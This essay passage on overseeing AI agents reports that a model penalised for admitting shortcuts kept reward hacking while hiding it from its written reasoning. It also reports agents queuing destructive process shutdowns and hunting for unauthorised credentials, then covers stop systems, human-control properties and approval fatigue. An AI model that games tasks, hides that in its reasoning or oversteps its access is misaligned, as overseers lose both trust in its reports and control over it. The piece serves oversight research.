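Many agents write out their reasoning while they work, and a user might read it to decide whether to interrupt. Training can make this reasoning less reliable, as Google found by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run that penalized the model for taking shortcuts, which are ways to get a good score without doing the task properly, such as writing a program that passes the tests but doesn't work otherwise. The penalty also applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning.

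Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, gives figures from a small training run that was not part of any production model. During training, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

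Anyone who had monitored only the reasoning would have thought the model was cheating much less, when it was cheating more. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, every 100 at the start became 126. The unmentioned ones then rose from about 11 to 46, while the openly discussed ones fell only from about 89 to 80. The 61% drop would therefore mostly reflect a change in how the model wrote about its shortcuts.

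In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed about the same, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. Dragan and Popa cite the accident as a reason Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The actions of NVIDIA's Alpamayo also matched its stated reasons less often when training rewarded only those reasons.

A model's reasoning can become misleading even when nobody penalises the model for admitting to cheating. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, researchers used a common penalty that keeps a model close to its earlier version during training. The model learned to cheat while its reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem, possibly because such reasoning was closer to what the earlier version would have written.

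Written reasoning can still be useful. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) say they believe their safety team at Google DeepMind has helped move the field away from dismissing it as often unfaithful. Even at the end of Google's accidental run, the model mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts. Users have good reason to stop an agent if they read that it is about to cheat, but they can't conclude that all is well just because they read nothing suspicious.

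### Stopping within 35 seconds

OpenAI has a central system, Control Room, for stopping the models in its research. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job, and also halts it if the system itself goes down.

The 35 seconds are counted from the decision, so they don't include the time it takes to notice a problem. A car at 50 km/h would travel almost 490 metres in that time. The delay is short for a training job that runs for days, but a single command can do a lot of damage in less time. One of Anthropic's agents tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 groups of programs and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of processors. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran, but a stop command issued 35 seconds later might have come too late.

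OpenAI combines stopping with sandboxes (closed environments that limit what a model can reach), safeguards that block actions, and monitoring, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026. Control Room serves the company's own research, so it doesn't give customers a stop button.

Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its models, published in September 2026, requires them to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal. The draft was not yet part of their training at that point. Such a rule works only if the model learns to follow it, whereas a system like Control Room is supposed to stop the output whatever the model has learned. An agent that accepts shutdown could stop more safely, however, because it could finish or reverse its current step. An agent cut off halfway through moving a database may leave some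 of the data in the old place and some in the new.

### Four properties of a controllable system

To make tracking and tracing usable for engineers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues propose four properties that a system under meaningful human control should have. Their examples are a car and a program that scores job applicants, but the properties also fit software agents.

*An explicit boundary around what the system ought to do* is narrower than one around what it can do. In one of Anthropic's incidents, an agent got a login error and began searching the computer for other credentials. It might have been able to use them, but nobody had authorised it to. Auto mode's default list of more than 20 kinds of forbidden action is an attempt to write such a boundary down. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues expect moral boundaries to remain blurred, so people have to decide when a system may cross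 them.

*Compatible ideas of the task and of each other's abilities.* The user and the agent understood "old branches" differently. An agent can prevent such misunderstandings by asking, and Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. When it stopped by itself, it most often did so to offer a choice between approaches (35% of the time). The answers to such questions depend on what the user wants, which was not true of most questions in Du and colleagues' driving experiment.

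*Enough ability and authority to act on one's responsibility.* People's ability to control a system should be at least as great as their authority over it, and their authority at least as great as their responsibility. An approval button gives the user authority over every command. But after 50 requests, the testers caught only about one dangerous command in 20, so their ability was far less than their authority. It would be unfair to hold such a user fully responsible for the damage just because they clicked "approve".

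Supervising drivers also become less alert when errors are rare. But they have to respond while traffic keeps moving, whereas the user of a coding agent can leave a request unanswered and read it carefully later.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want links in both directions between a system's actions and people who know that they are responsible. An investigator should be able to trace any outcome back to the human decisions behind it, and the people who made those decisions should have been aware of their responsibility at the time. A log of approvals provides the first link by recording who clicked, but it doesn't provide the second if the person clicked out of habit. Approving a plan is probably better for the second link, since people seem to give plans more thought.

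### Actions that can wait

In Anthropic's study, only 0.8% of agents' actions on the public interface appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The figure is rough because Claude classified the actions and Anthropic often could not tell whether an action was real or part of a test. At that rate, an agent that asked for approval only before irreversible actions would make about eight requests per 1,000 actions. Its user would be much less likely to reach 50 requests, the point after which the testers caught almost nothing.

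People can review much of the rest afterwards. Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, has agents work on research overnight and return finished code changes for engineers to review in the morning. The engineers can reject a bad change before anybody uses it. Nobody can review a car's braking this way, because the motorcyclist behind has to react as soon as the car brakes.

Agents can also do all the reversible work first and hold back the last step. An agent could draft ten emails and ask once before sending them, or fill a shopping basket and leave the payment to the user. But fewer requests won't be enough if people don't understand them, as the testers' poor results early in their sessions may indicate. A request could state the consequence in plain words, such as "This command will delete 14 branches from the shared server." Separate software that inspects the command should write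 this sentence, because the agent may be wrong about what its command would delete.
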